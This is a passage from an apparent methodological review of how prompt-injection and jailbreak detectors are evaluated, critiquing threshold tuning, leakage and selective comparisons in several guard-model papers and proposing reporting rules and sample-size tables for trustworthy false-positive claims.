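Tuning adds 9 to 12 points on two datasets and less than one point on the others. These are minimum gains, because Goehausen and Sousa aimed for a given FPR rather than the highest F1. The gains shown average only 1.6 points across the 14 datasets that contain attacks. On BIPIA, though, the retuned score would move Gate AI from seventh place to first.

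The paper acknowledges that this retuning is "double-dipping", because each threshold is chosen and scored on the same prompts. On BIPIA, with 125 prompts, some of the gain may be optimistic bias from this reuse, and the rest is transfer loss.

The single threshold seems to be too strict for the two difficult datasets. *Gate AI on the Public Prompt-Injection Leaderboard* (2026), Constellation Network's post announcing the product, attributes the low score on ILION-Bench to Gate AI flagging too much. This is inconsistent with the paper's numbers. An FPR of 1% means about 33 false alarms in the whole collection, and about 23 were on the two datasets that contain only benign prompts. The remaining ten or so can't explain an F1 of 74.6% on ILION-Bench's 400 prompts unless very few of those prompts are attacks, so Gate AI must have missed many attacks there.

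### How Goehausen and Sousa set the headline threshold

The paper gives two accounts of how its headline threshold was chosen. According to the section on operating points and the conclusion, the threshold was found by searching the same out-of-fold predictions used to report the result. According to the section on comparisons, it was picked from inner-validation data, without using the prompts it is scored on.

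The second account matches a different threshold in the same paper. In each of the five folds, the researchers set aside 15% of the training data and chose the threshold that maximized F1 on it. The median of the five thresholds is 0.5, which the paper calls the natural threshold. It gives an F1 of 98.7% and an FPR of 4.2%. The first account is probably right about the headline threshold, because that threshold has to satisfy the 1% limit, which the five inner thresholds were not chosen to meet.

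The difference matters little for prompts from the same sources. If a threshold were set on the reported data, with about 3,260 benign prompts and a 1% FPR limit, its true FPR would have a 90% chance of being between 0.7% and 1.3%. Tuning one threshold on all 12,111 prompts could also inflate F1 only a little. Gate AI may combine several thresholds, which could inflate it slightly more.

The five inner thresholds show how little F1 reveals about the operating point.

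| Fold | Threshold | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 98.61% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 98.68% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 98.48% |
| 4 | 0.40 | 98.64% |
| 5 | 0.55 | 98.60% |

The thresholds range from 0.20 to 0.65, while F1 varies by only 0.2 points. Goehausen and Sousa describe the thresholds as tightly clustered, but the range covers almost half the scale. They also treat the clustering as a sign that nothing leaked between folds. Even tight clustering would not rule out leakage, because copies spread evenly over the folds would make the folds more alike.

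F1 is stable because most of the prompts are attacks and few scores fall in the middle of the scale. The FPR could still vary a lot between these thresholds, but the paper doesn't list it by fold. In the overall results, moving from the headline threshold to the natural one changes F1 by only 1.3 points but quadruples the false alarms.

### How Gate AI compares with its rivals

Goehausen and Sousa's abstract states that every external comparison uses a threshold retuned to the competitor's published false positive rate (FPR), but a note under the results table describes a narrower rule. For each dataset, they go through the competitors from best to worst until they find one with a published FPR for which retuning improves Gate AI's score. If every such retuning would lower the score, they omit the matched comparison.

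On the Deepset data, this rule skips the strongest competitors and selects Vigil, which Gate AI beats by 30 points. The best competitor, Sentinel v2, is 2.8 points behind Gate AI at the single threshold. The matched comparisons never include a case where matching hurt Gate AI, because the rule removes those cases.

This rule does not apply to the separate column for Lakera Guard, a commercial rival. That column includes a result where the retuned threshold lowers Gate AI's F1 on the Deepset data from 90.8% to 88.7%. But only two of the seven comparisons with Lakera match a published FPR. Lakera had published no FPR for three of the datasets, so Goehausen and Sousa assumed 1%, and they kept the single threshold on the two benign-only datasets. They mark all five exceptions, but Constellation Network presents the chart as a comparison at matched FPR on all seven datasets.

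Some of the error bars are too narrow. On ILION-Bench, competitors had published results for 380 prompts, so Goehausen and Sousa drew samples of 380 from their own 400 and reported a 95% interval of about 0.837 to 0.854 for an F1 of 0.845. Leaving out 20 prompts at random would produce an interval about that wide, but it doesn't include the uncertainty from having only 400 prompts. If the dataset is roughly balanced, an ordinary interval would run from about 0.81 to 0.88, which would put Lakera's 0.809 at the edge of the interval instead of clearly outside it.

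A larger problem is that Gate AI trained on each of these datasets and most of its rivals probably did not. The headline result comes from ordinary five-fold cross-validation, so the model scoring each test prompt had trained on about 80% of the prompts from the same dataset. For NotInject, that is about 270 of the 339 prompts. The paper reports an FPR of 2.7% for Gate AI on NotInject, compared with a published 12.4% for Lakera, but training on similar prompts may explain much of the difference. Goehausen and Sousa treat competitors' tests of their own products as upper bounds because of possible training overlap, and the same caution applies to Gate AI.

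Constellation Network also overstates the ranking. Gate AI comes first on 8 of the 16 datasets, second on 3 and third on 1. The company says the other four either have no published competitor or are within statistical noise of the leader. But on HarmBench, Gate AI is fifth with an F1 of 94.3%, against 98.9% for WildGuard. That gap is larger than the sampling error, which would be about two points either way with 317 prompts.

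### Checks for leakage

Goehausen and Sousa ran several checks for leakage. In one, according to the paper, they compared the detector's existing predictions with shuffled labels. This check can't detect leakage, because shuffled labels are unrelated to any fixed set of predictions. The AUROC will be close to 0.5 even if every test prompt was also in the training data.

Constellation Network describes a different procedure, in which the team retrained the final classifier on the shuffled labels. The reported F1 of 84.44% fits this version better. It is exactly the score from flagging every input, which a classifier trained on random labels would tend to do when 73% of the labels are "attack". Scoring the existing predictions against the shuffled labels would have given about 71% to 73%.

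Retraining the model on shuffled labels makes the check more useful, because the model could then score well by memorizing rows that appear in both the training and test data. The check would still miss shared templates and paraphrases, because shuffling gives near-copies unrelated labels.

The grouped split could measure that kind of leakage. Goehausen and Sousa ran cross-validation a second time with near-duplicates kept in the same fold, and defined the leakage as the difference in F1 between the two runs. In the abstract and conclusion, they cite the grouped run as support for the headline score, which they make clear comes from the ungrouped run. But the difference appears in neither the paper's text nor the company's post.

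The company's post reports a leave-one-dataset-out result that the paper's text omits, in which F1 falls from 97.4% to 94.6%. The drop is modest, but F1 has little room to fall when 73% of the collection is attacks. The post also says that the team retrained only the "decision-stage classifier". If Gate AI's earlier stages had learned from the held-out dataset, the reported drop would be too small.

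### The best run of a sweep

Corll trained Mirror, a linear classifier that uses short character sequences, on 5,000 prompts. The attacks and benign prompts match in language, format, topic and approximate length, which is meant to stop the classifier from using those features as shortcuts. The main result comes from the best run of a search over settings, tested on 248 attacks and 276 benign prompts.

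| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms | FPR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | 238 of 248 | 31 of 276 | 11.2% | 0.921 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 110 of 248 | 14 of 276 | 5.1% | 0.591 |

Corll doesn't say which data were used to choose the best run, or how many runs there were. Corll set the test prompts aside before training, checked that none of them appeared word for word in the training data, and kept the threshold at its natural value of zero. These precautions rule out some sources of inflation, but not choosing the best run by its test score. The 0.921 is optimistic if Corll did that, but not if Corll chose the run using a validation set or cross-validation on the training data.

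Reporting only the best of several runs would raise Mirror's score by little compared with its 33-point lead over Prompt Guard 2. The paper's 95% interval for F1 is 0.895 to 0.943, which implies a standard error of about 1.2 points. The best of ten independent runs would gain about 1.9 points by chance. The real gain would be smaller, because runs with different settings tend to make the same mistakes when tested on the same prompts.

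Another part of Mirror's lead comes from the operating point. Prompt Guard 2 ran at its default threshold and flagged fewer attacks and fewer benign prompts. Both detectors have a detection rate between eight and nine times their FPR, so a prompt flagged by either is about equally likely to be a real attack. On 1,000 requests with ten attacks, Mirror would catch nine or ten attacks and raise 111 false alarms, while Prompt Guard 2 would catch four and raise 50. Comparing them at the same FPR would show how much of the gap remains.

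The test prompts also favor Mirror, because Corll selected them from public collections to cover the same four languages and eight kinds of attack as the training data. On 2,386 harmless security documents, many of which quote or discuss attacks, Mirror flagged 51.9% and Prompt Guard 2 flagged 21.3%. Raising Mirror's threshold reduced its false positive rate on these documents to 12.3%, but the paper doesn't report how many attacks it would catch at that threshold.

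Corll discloses leakage in earlier versions of the project. In a comparison of matched and unmatched training data, 18.6% of the evaluation data had leaked into the unmatched training set and 7% into the matched one. The leak made the rival method look better than Corll's own and, if unnoticed, would have reversed the conclusion. After fixing the leak, Corll checked for overlap by comparing text hashes, which don't detect reworded prompts or shared templates.

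A cleaner test of the matching idea used three random seeds and the same test set throughout. F1 averaged 0.837 (standard deviation 0.005) with fully matched training data and 0.788 (standard deviation 0.002) with none, a difference too large to have come from choosing a lucky seed.

Corll also excluded the paraphrased JailbreakBench prompts after seeing poor results on them. Such exclusions can inflate the overall performance a paper reports, but Corll discloses the results and the reason for the exclusion, and Prompt Guard 2 did equally badly on those prompts.

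### Choosing models by their three best folds

None of these three papers uses its best fold as the headline score. *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht, 2026) describes a related classifier, which won a competition to detect harmful German tweets. Its developers used the best folds to choose models. It classifies tweets rather than chatbot prompts, but it is useful here because they published the score of every fold, which is rare.

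The competition had four tasks, scored by macro-F1, which averages the F1 of each class so that rare classes count as much as common ones. The team trained each candidate model five times, leaving out a different fold each time. They ranked candidates by the average score of their three best folds and used the three models from those folds in the final system. The table shows how this selection affects the scores of their largest model, which was fine-tuned to write out the label.

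| Task | Average of five folds | Average of three best | Best fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to action | 86.6 | 86.8 | 87.0 |
| Defamation | 81.5 | 83.8 | 84.3 |
| Attacks on the democratic order | 68.2 | 70.8 | 71.8 |
| Violence | 54.3 | 59.2 | 62.6 |

Reporting the best fold would have added less than half a point for calls to action but more than eight points for violence. The violence task has six classes, and the rarest has only 27 real examples, which is five or six per fold. A few tweets can therefore change the macro-F1 considerably.

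The fold scores also support the earlier argument that the best fold is mostly the easiest test set. On the violence task, the second and fifth folds are among the three best for all ten combinations of model and training method that the team lists. If the differences between folds came from luck in each training run, the best folds would vary from one model to the next.

Steigerwald and colleagues estimated how a combination of models would perform by scoring every tweet using only the copies that had not trained on it, including copies from the weaker folds. They used this as their performance estimate instead of the inflated averages. This method removes the bias from picking the best folds, but not the bias from comparing many combinations and keeping the best.

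Over all 24 results (six submissions on four tasks), the estimates differed from the hidden test scores by an average of 3.3 points. The correlation was 0.95, in large part because some tasks are easier than others. Within the violence task, which has the rarest classes, the correlation was −0.61. The estimate rose from 51.6 to 66.3 between the first submission and the last, while the test score fell from 53.4 to 51.1. The team overfit to the estimate on this task even though the split was sound.

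For each task, the team's headline score is the highest test score among its six submissions, a choice it made from the test results rather than by cross-validation.

| Task | Test score of the submission with the best estimate | Highest test score |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to action | 89.6 | 89.6 |
| Defamation | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| Attacks on the democratic order | 64.4 | 71.6 |
| Violence | 51.1 | 54.8 |

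If the team had been allowed only the submission with the best internal estimate, its score would have been the same on two tasks, 3.7 points lower on violence and 7.3 points lower on attacks on the democratic order. The team publishes all 24 pairs of scores, so readers can make this comparison.

### How common these choices are

No one appears to have published a count of how many safety classifier papers report their best fold or run, or tune a threshold on test data. In neighboring fields, Kapoor and Narayanan collected cases of leakage from many areas of science that use machine learning, and Arp and colleagues reviewed pitfalls in computer security research in 2022. Neither review can give a rate for guard models and jailbreak detectors, most of which are newer.

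These examples can't show how common such choices are either. Readers can see Goehausen and Sousa's selective comparisons only because they wrote down their rule, and can see GuardNet's inconsistencies because the team printed error rates next to each F1 score. A paper that gave a single score with no explanation could contain the same choices and appear to have fewer problems.

Some developers report how much their results vary. *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (2026) gives each classifier's mean and standard deviation over five folds, along with results on a separate test set. Jacob and colleagues disclosed that PromptShield is sensitive to the choice of validation prompts. An outside team, rather than MTK's developers, found out how high MTK's released seeds ranked.

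The evidence on undisclosed operating points is slightly better. When Goehausen and Sousa gathered published results for competing detectors, they found F1 and recall most often and the FPR least often. They had an interest in finding fault with competitors, and they looked only at results on their chosen datasets. But the shortage of published FPRs also limited their own comparisons, because they couldn't match operating points that competitors hadn't reported.

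## Reporting rules that would make a score trustworthy

Developers can avoid most of the inflation described so far, or at least let readers see it. The table lists the nine things every report on a safety classifier should include at minimum.

| What to report | Inflation it removes or exposes | Cost | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim: which prompts, from where, and what counts as an attack | A score on familiar sources passing for one on new sources | A few sentences | Errors in the score itself |
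| Random, grouped and source-held-out splits side by side | Gains from shared text, templates and sources | About three times the training runs | Sources unlike any in the collection |
| Every fold and seed, with the mean and spread | Gains from picking the best one | Extra runs for the seeds | Luck that all runs share |
| A threshold fixed before testing, with its value and calibration data | Gains from tuning on the test set | Benign prompts set aside for calibration | Traffic that differs from the calibration data |
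| TPR at a stated FPR, and the FPR on real traffic | A high AUROC with few attacks caught | Collecting and checking benign traffic | Attacks missed in that traffic |
| Results for each source and attack family | Easy families hiding weak ones | A longer table | Families nobody has collected |
| Equal tuning of all detectors | Leads that come from the operating point | Running rivals on the calibration data | Rivals' undisclosed training data |
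| A duplicate audit | Gains from copies nobody noticed | Computing time and some manual checks | Overlap with a base model's pretraining data |
| Confidence intervals that respect groups | False precision | Wider intervals | Bias, which no interval corrects |

### The claim and the data

Which score belongs in the abstract depends on the claim being made. A company that filters one stable stream of prompts can lead with the score from a grouped split. A company that releases a guard for public use should lead with the score on held-out sources, because its users' prompts will come from new sources. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, similarly advises evaluators to define what they want to measure before choosing a test.

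Developers should also state what a detection means. Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 model replies that an automatic grader had marked as harmful, and only 3 met a stricter definition of usable harm. They therefore treat the true positive rate (TPR) as the share of attack prompts detected, rather than the share of harm prevented.

Running five folds for each of the three kinds of split takes 15 training runs instead of 5. A developer whose guard is expensive to train can use a single train/test split of each kind, which takes three runs. The results will be noisier, but a drop of ten points or more will still be visible if the test sets are large.

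Variation between random seeds should be measured separately, by repeating the run with different seeds on a fixed split. Five seeds are enough to show whether one scored unusually well, but they give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one. Detectors that compare prompts with a reference bank should also be tested on several draws of the bank, as Tehabsim and colleagues recommend.

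A useful duplicate audit gives the number of exact copies, near-copies and shared templates between the training, calibration and test data, along with the tool and cut-off used to find them. Developers with private training data can publish a hash of each prompt instead of its text. Anyone could then check a public benchmark for exact copies of those prompts, though not for paraphrases.

Papers should report the detection rate for each attack family, along with the number of prompts tested, because a classifier with a good average can still miss most attacks in one family. On Mistral, MTK caught an average of 60.8% of attacks at a 5% budget but only 10.8% of the AutoDAN family. The number of prompts matters because a rate measured on a small family is imprecise. On Llama 2, MTK caught 14 of 19 prompts in one family of persuasive attacks, so its true detection rate for such prompts could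 be anywhere from about 49% to 91%.

### A threshold published with the model

NeuralTrust's *Prompt Guard OSS Small*, a jailbreak detector released with results from August 2026, shows how simple it is to publish a threshold. A small file alongside the model gives the threshold, −1.34375, and the maximum false positive rate it was meant to allow, 1%. The threshold applies to the difference between the model's raw outputs for "jailbreak" and "benign", and corresponds to a jailbreak probability of about 0.207. NeuralTrust chose the threshold on validation data and warns that the usual threshold of 0.5 will not reproduce its results.

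Because the threshold is fixed, anyone can measure how well it transfers. NeuralTrust did this on nine outside benchmarks, five of which contain benign prompts.

| Benchmark | Attacks caught | Benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| S-Labs | 80.6% | 9.4% |
| Safe Guard | 86.6% | 20.9% |
| NotInject (benign prompts only) | – | 33.9% |
| Rogue Security | 78.6% | 36.9% |
| SPML | 95.2% | 83.4% |

The detector is 99.2% accurate on NeuralTrust's own test data, but its false positive rate is at least nine times the 1% limit on every outside benchmark. NotInject is deliberately difficult, and the benchmarks may define attacks differently from NeuralTrust, so ordinary traffic could produce fewer false alarms. NeuralTrust advises users to recalibrate on their own traffic.

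F1 would have hidden the worst of these results. On SPML, the detector's respectable-looking F1 of 87.2% is slightly below the roughly 88% it would get by flagging every prompt. The 88% assumes that about 78% of SPML's prompts are attacks, as the published error rates imply. The other four benchmarks contain only attacks, so flagging everything would score 100%, compared with the detector's 95.6% to 97.8%.

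NeuralTrust's report still lacks several items from the table. It doesn't give the number of benign prompts used to set the threshold, the spread in scores between seeds or any confidence intervals. The training data is private, so outsiders can't check whether it includes prompts from the nine benchmarks.

### How many benign prompts a claim needs

A test needs at least 299 independent benign prompts to support a claim of an FPR below 1% with 95% confidence, even if the detector raises no false alarms. With 299 prompts, a detector with a true FPR of 1% would have less than a 5% chance (0.99^299) of raising none. A claim of an FPR below 0.1% needs at least 2,995 prompts. Both numbers follow from the Clopper–Pearson bound, an exact upper limit for a proportion, which also gives the number of prompts needed when there are some false alarms.

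| False alarms | Prompts needed to claim an FPR below 1% | Prompts needed to claim an FPR below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,290 |
| 5 | 1,049 | about 10,510 |
| 10 | 1,693 | about 16,960 |

The measured false-alarm rate has to be well below the claimed one. For example, ten false alarms in 1,693 prompts is a rate of 0.59%, which is only just low enough to support a claim of 1%.

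The smallest test, which allows no false alarms in 299 prompts, often fails good detectors. A detector with a true FPR of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of passing it, but about a 77% chance of passing the test that allows at most ten false alarms in 1,693 prompts. Developers should choose the number of prompts in advance, because adding more until the count fits a row of the table would lower the real confidence below 95%.

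Developers can also use the table to set a threshold if they decide beforehand how many false alarms to allow. With 1,049 calibration prompts, for example, the lowest threshold that flags at most five of them has a true FPR below 1% with 95% confidence.

These numbers hold only if the prompts are independent and come from the traffic that the claim is about. If 300 prompts are 100 sets of three near-copies, zero false alarms may only support a claim that the false alarm rate is at most 3%. If the prompts are curated instructions and the claim is about a public chatbot, no number of them is enough to support it.

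### A frozen rule and a second split

Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, show how to specify a whole evaluation in advance. Their system monitors a stream of attack prompts, rather than classifying single prompts, and raises an alarm if none of the known attack methods explains the last several prompts. A false alarm is an alarm on a stream that contains only known attacks.

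The team held out each attack method in turn and treated it as unseen. They chose the threshold using only the remaining, known methods. It was the lowest of 1,183 preset values that triggered an alarm on at most 3.1% of validation streams from a single known method and at most 5.2% of those that switched between two known methods.

They then repeated the evaluation on a second random split. They used the same selection rule to choose a new threshold and kept all other settings the same.

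| | First split | Second split |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 2.386 | 2.374 |
| False alarms, one known method | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| False alarms, switch between known methods | 3.5% | 4.4% |
| Unseen methods detected | 46.6% | 41.4% |

Detection fell by five points, although the threshold barely moved and false alarms stayed within the limits. A paper that reported only the first split would have given the higher detection rate without showing how much it could vary. Qian and colleagues point out that both splits draw on the same pool of examples, so the second split checks how much the result depends on the choice of split but doesn't test the classifier on independent data.

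Freezing the threshold also exposed a failure in CUSUM, a standard technique for detecting changes in a stream. CUSUM met both limits on the validation streams but then raised alarms on 99.1% of the test streams that switched between known methods. The validation streams had been too short to show how CUSUM accumulates evidence over time. When the team made them as long as the test streams, CUSUM detected no unseen methods.

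The main comparison, on longer streams, is a good model for tuning baselines equally. Each method used the most sensitive threshold that met the same two limits. These thresholds ranged from about 2.6 to 10^39, so a single shared threshold would have been meaningless. The team also reported how many false alarms each method actually raised. One method detected 72.0% of the unseen attacks with 8 false alarms in 1,835 streams, and another detected 64.8% with none, so part of the first method's lead may come from a looser operating point.

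The team computed its confidence intervals by resampling whole attack methods, which keeps each method's configurations together. The main detector found 45.8% of the unseen attacks in this comparison, with an interval of 33.5% to 62.7%. Treating the evaluation's 330 configurations as independent would have given an interval no wider than about 40% to 51%. That would have been too narrow, because the configurations come from only 11 attack methods and a new method could differ from all of them.

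The same issue affects results that count altered copies. In July 2026, NeuralTrust tested its jailbreak detection on 21,600 prompts, which it expanded through obfuscation and other rewording to about 129,600 inputs, or six versions of each prompt. If the detector tends to get all six right or all six wrong, a confidence interval that treats them as independent would be too narrow by a factor of up to 2.4.

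### A procedure that can return "not certified"

Most threshold searches return a threshold however weak the evidence for it is. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, describes one that can decline. It decides which predictions of an image classifier to accept and which to pass to a person, with the goal of keeping the error rate among accepted predictions below a target:

1. Fix all the candidate rules before looking at any calibration labels. Gogulapati used five confidence scores, 21 thresholds for each and three sizes of calibration set, which makes 315 rules.
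2. For each rule, count the accepted predictions and the errors among them, and compute the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the error rate.
3. Divide the allowed 5% chance of a wrong bound among the 315 rules, so that all the bounds hold together with 95% confidence.
4. Discard any rule that accepts fewer than 20 calibration images or has a bound above the target. For each score and calibration size, choose the remaining rule that accepts the most images.
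5. If no rule remains, return "not certified" and accept nothing.

At a target of 5%, three of the five scores got a certificate with 250 calibration images, and all five did with 1,000. The rule chosen for entropy, one of the five scores, accepted 846 calibration images with 15 errors, a measured error rate of 1.8%. The upper bound on its error rate was 4.0%, and its error rate on the test set was 2.05%.

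A guard's developer could use the same procedure with benign prompts in place of accepted predictions and false alarms in place of errors. The more rules the developer searches, the more benign prompts the certificate requires. Certifying an FPR of at most 1% takes 299 benign prompts without a false alarm if the developer tests one preset threshold, but about 870 if the developer searches 315 rules. For an FPR of at most 0.1%, the number rises from about 3,000 to about 8,700.

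Gogulapati's experiment used one training seed and ordinary images from a single dataset, CIFAR-10. The guarantee holds only if future inputs come from the same source as the calibration data, and the paper doesn't test shifted data, despite the name. The procedure also doesn't guarantee a useful detector, since a guard that never flags anything would easily get a certificate for its FPR. Developers would still need to report the TPR at the certified threshold.

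### Existing checklists and standards

*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a 32-item checklist for research that uses machine learning to support scientific claims. It covers much of the table above. Authors must define the population their claim is about, describe the data splits and how they chose the final model, justify the baselines, explain how they handled duplicates and related samples, and give uncertainty estimates and evidence of external validity. The items don't mention the decision threshold, the data used to set it or the false-positive rate at which a detector operates, so a paper on a guard model could address every item and still omit the model's operating point.

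REFORMS also excludes most guard papers from its scope. Kapoor and colleagues leave out research on new machine learning methods, though they think parts of the checklist could be useful there. They also exclude predictive analytics, such as predicting clicks on advertisements, partly because companies can often easily check whether the predictions came true. That reason doesn't apply to a guard, because usually nobody finds out when it misses an attack.

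Checklists seem to change what researchers publish. Kapoor and colleagues cite a finding that only about half the papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, came with code and data in 2018. After the conference introduced a checklist in 2019, more than 75% did, even though sharing was optional. Some of that rise might have happened anyway. Kapoor and colleagues also cite a study of 1,792 biomedical papers whose authors had promised to share data on request, and 93% of them did not. Guard developers should therefore publish a file with every test prompt's score, label, source and group when their paper comes out, so that readers can compute the results at any threshold and for any family.

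There appears to be no published standard for how developers should report a guard model's error rates. The nearest documents cover other tasks:

- NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide in January 2026 from the US standards agency. The guide covers benchmark tests of language models and AI agents.
- The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on that draft but leaves safeguard testing out of scope, including automated tests of refusals.
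- AMTSO's *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026), from an association that sets standards for testing anti-malware software, was still a draft at version 0.1 in June.
- SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) is one laboratory's plan for testing commercial products. SecureIQLab lists 32 scenarios covering inputs, outputs and retrieved documents. NSS Labs has a similar plan that includes prompt injection and evasion.

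The two laboratories' plans could give buyers independent results, but they don't bind a developer who writes a paper or publishes a model.

Some organizations already disclose unflattering error rates, even though no standard requires it. MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, uses a language model to grade replies in its jailbreak benchmark and reports that this grader has a false-safe rate of 17.1% and a false-unsafe rate of 29.7%. Readers can therefore see that small differences between the tested models may come from the grader.

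### Rewriting a headline claim

Suppose the developers of an invented detector called Heron write that it "detects jailbreaks with 99% accuracy". A version that follows the rules might read:

> Heron flags English jailbreak prompts sent to general chatbots. Its developers trained it on 12 public datasets after removing near-copies, which made up 6% of the prompts. Before testing, they set the threshold to 0.83, which flagged 1% of 5,000 benign WildChat prompts. At that threshold, Heron catches 97% of attacks on a random split and 88% when related prompts are kept on the same side of the split. It catches an average of 71% when each dataset is left out of training in turn (95% interval 60% to 82%), with results for single datasets ranging from 34% to 97%. Across five seeds, the 71% average has a standard deviation of 0.9 points. On 10,000 benign prompts from another chat service, Heron flags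 1.9% (1.6% to 2.2%). The best of four rivals, calibrated on the same WildChat prompts, catches 66% of the same attacks and flags 1.7% of the same benign prompts.

This paragraph is much longer, but it lets a buyer see that Heron loses nine points when related prompts stay together and another 17 on new datasets, and that its false alarms nearly double on new traffic. The five-point lead over the best rival is too small to show which classifier is better, since results vary widely between datasets and the rival raises slightly fewer false alarms. An abstract has room for one sentence: "Heron catches 71% of jailbreaks from datasets it was not trained on, while flagging 1.9% of benign prompts from a new chat service."

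### Objections to stricter reporting

Private test sets would prevent some leakage, and several organizations use them. MLCommons doesn't disclose the attacks in its jailbreak benchmark, and NIST (2026) has started a program that tests volunteers' AI models on data the volunteers can't see. But a hidden test set becomes outdated as attackers invent new methods, and outsiders can't check it for duplicates or wrong labels.

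Repeated submissions also make a hidden test less reliable. If a developer submits ten equally good versions of a detector with a true accuracy of 90%, the best score on 1,000 hidden prompts will be about 1.5 points too high if the versions make independent errors. The organizers can limit this by capping submissions and publishing all of each developer's scores. They can also replace part of the test set each year and release the old prompts for inspection. An old test still measures how well a detector catches the attacks that were in use when the test was written, so an old score remains useful as long as nobody presents it as current.

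The objection to leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation is stronger, because the result depends on which datasets the developer collects. Fomin's probe caught more than twice as large a share of the harmful requests in AdvBench as in HarmBench, so including only one of them could change the average a lot. The held-out dataset will also look easy if the others are closely related to it. No rule entirely removes developers' influence over the result, but they can reduce it by listing the datasets before they train anything, holding out related ones together, and publishing every result instead of only the average.

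LODO's seventeen rounds of training take little compute for a linear probe but may take too much for a large guard. Its developer can instead sort the datasets into five blocks and hold out one block at a time, which takes no more runs than ordinary five-fold cross-validation. The scores will probably be somewhat lower than under LODO, because each model trains on fewer datasets.

The last objection is that a fixed threshold penalizes a detector that users are supposed to tune. NeuralTrust's advice to recalibrate suggests that its detector is meant to be tuned, so the 83.4% FPR on SPML is weak evidence of how it would perform after recalibration. One answer is to report results at several fixed thresholds, as NeuralTrust does for its jailbreak detection. At a threshold of 0.95, it catches 91.2% of attacks with an FPR of 2.1%. At 0.85, it catches 92.0% with an FPR of about 2.3%, estimated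 from the published precision.

It is better to freeze the tuning procedure than the threshold itself, as Qian and colleagues did. The developer states how many local prompts a user needs and how to set the threshold from them, then tests that procedure on each new source, using some of its benign prompts for calibration and the rest for measurement. MTK stayed close to its 5% budget when Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated and tested it on separate prompts from ToxicChat. This kind of procedure requires only benign prompts from users. Tuning for the highest F1 also requires labeled attacks from the user's own traffic, which few users have, so a score that assumes such tuning describes a detector most users will never run.
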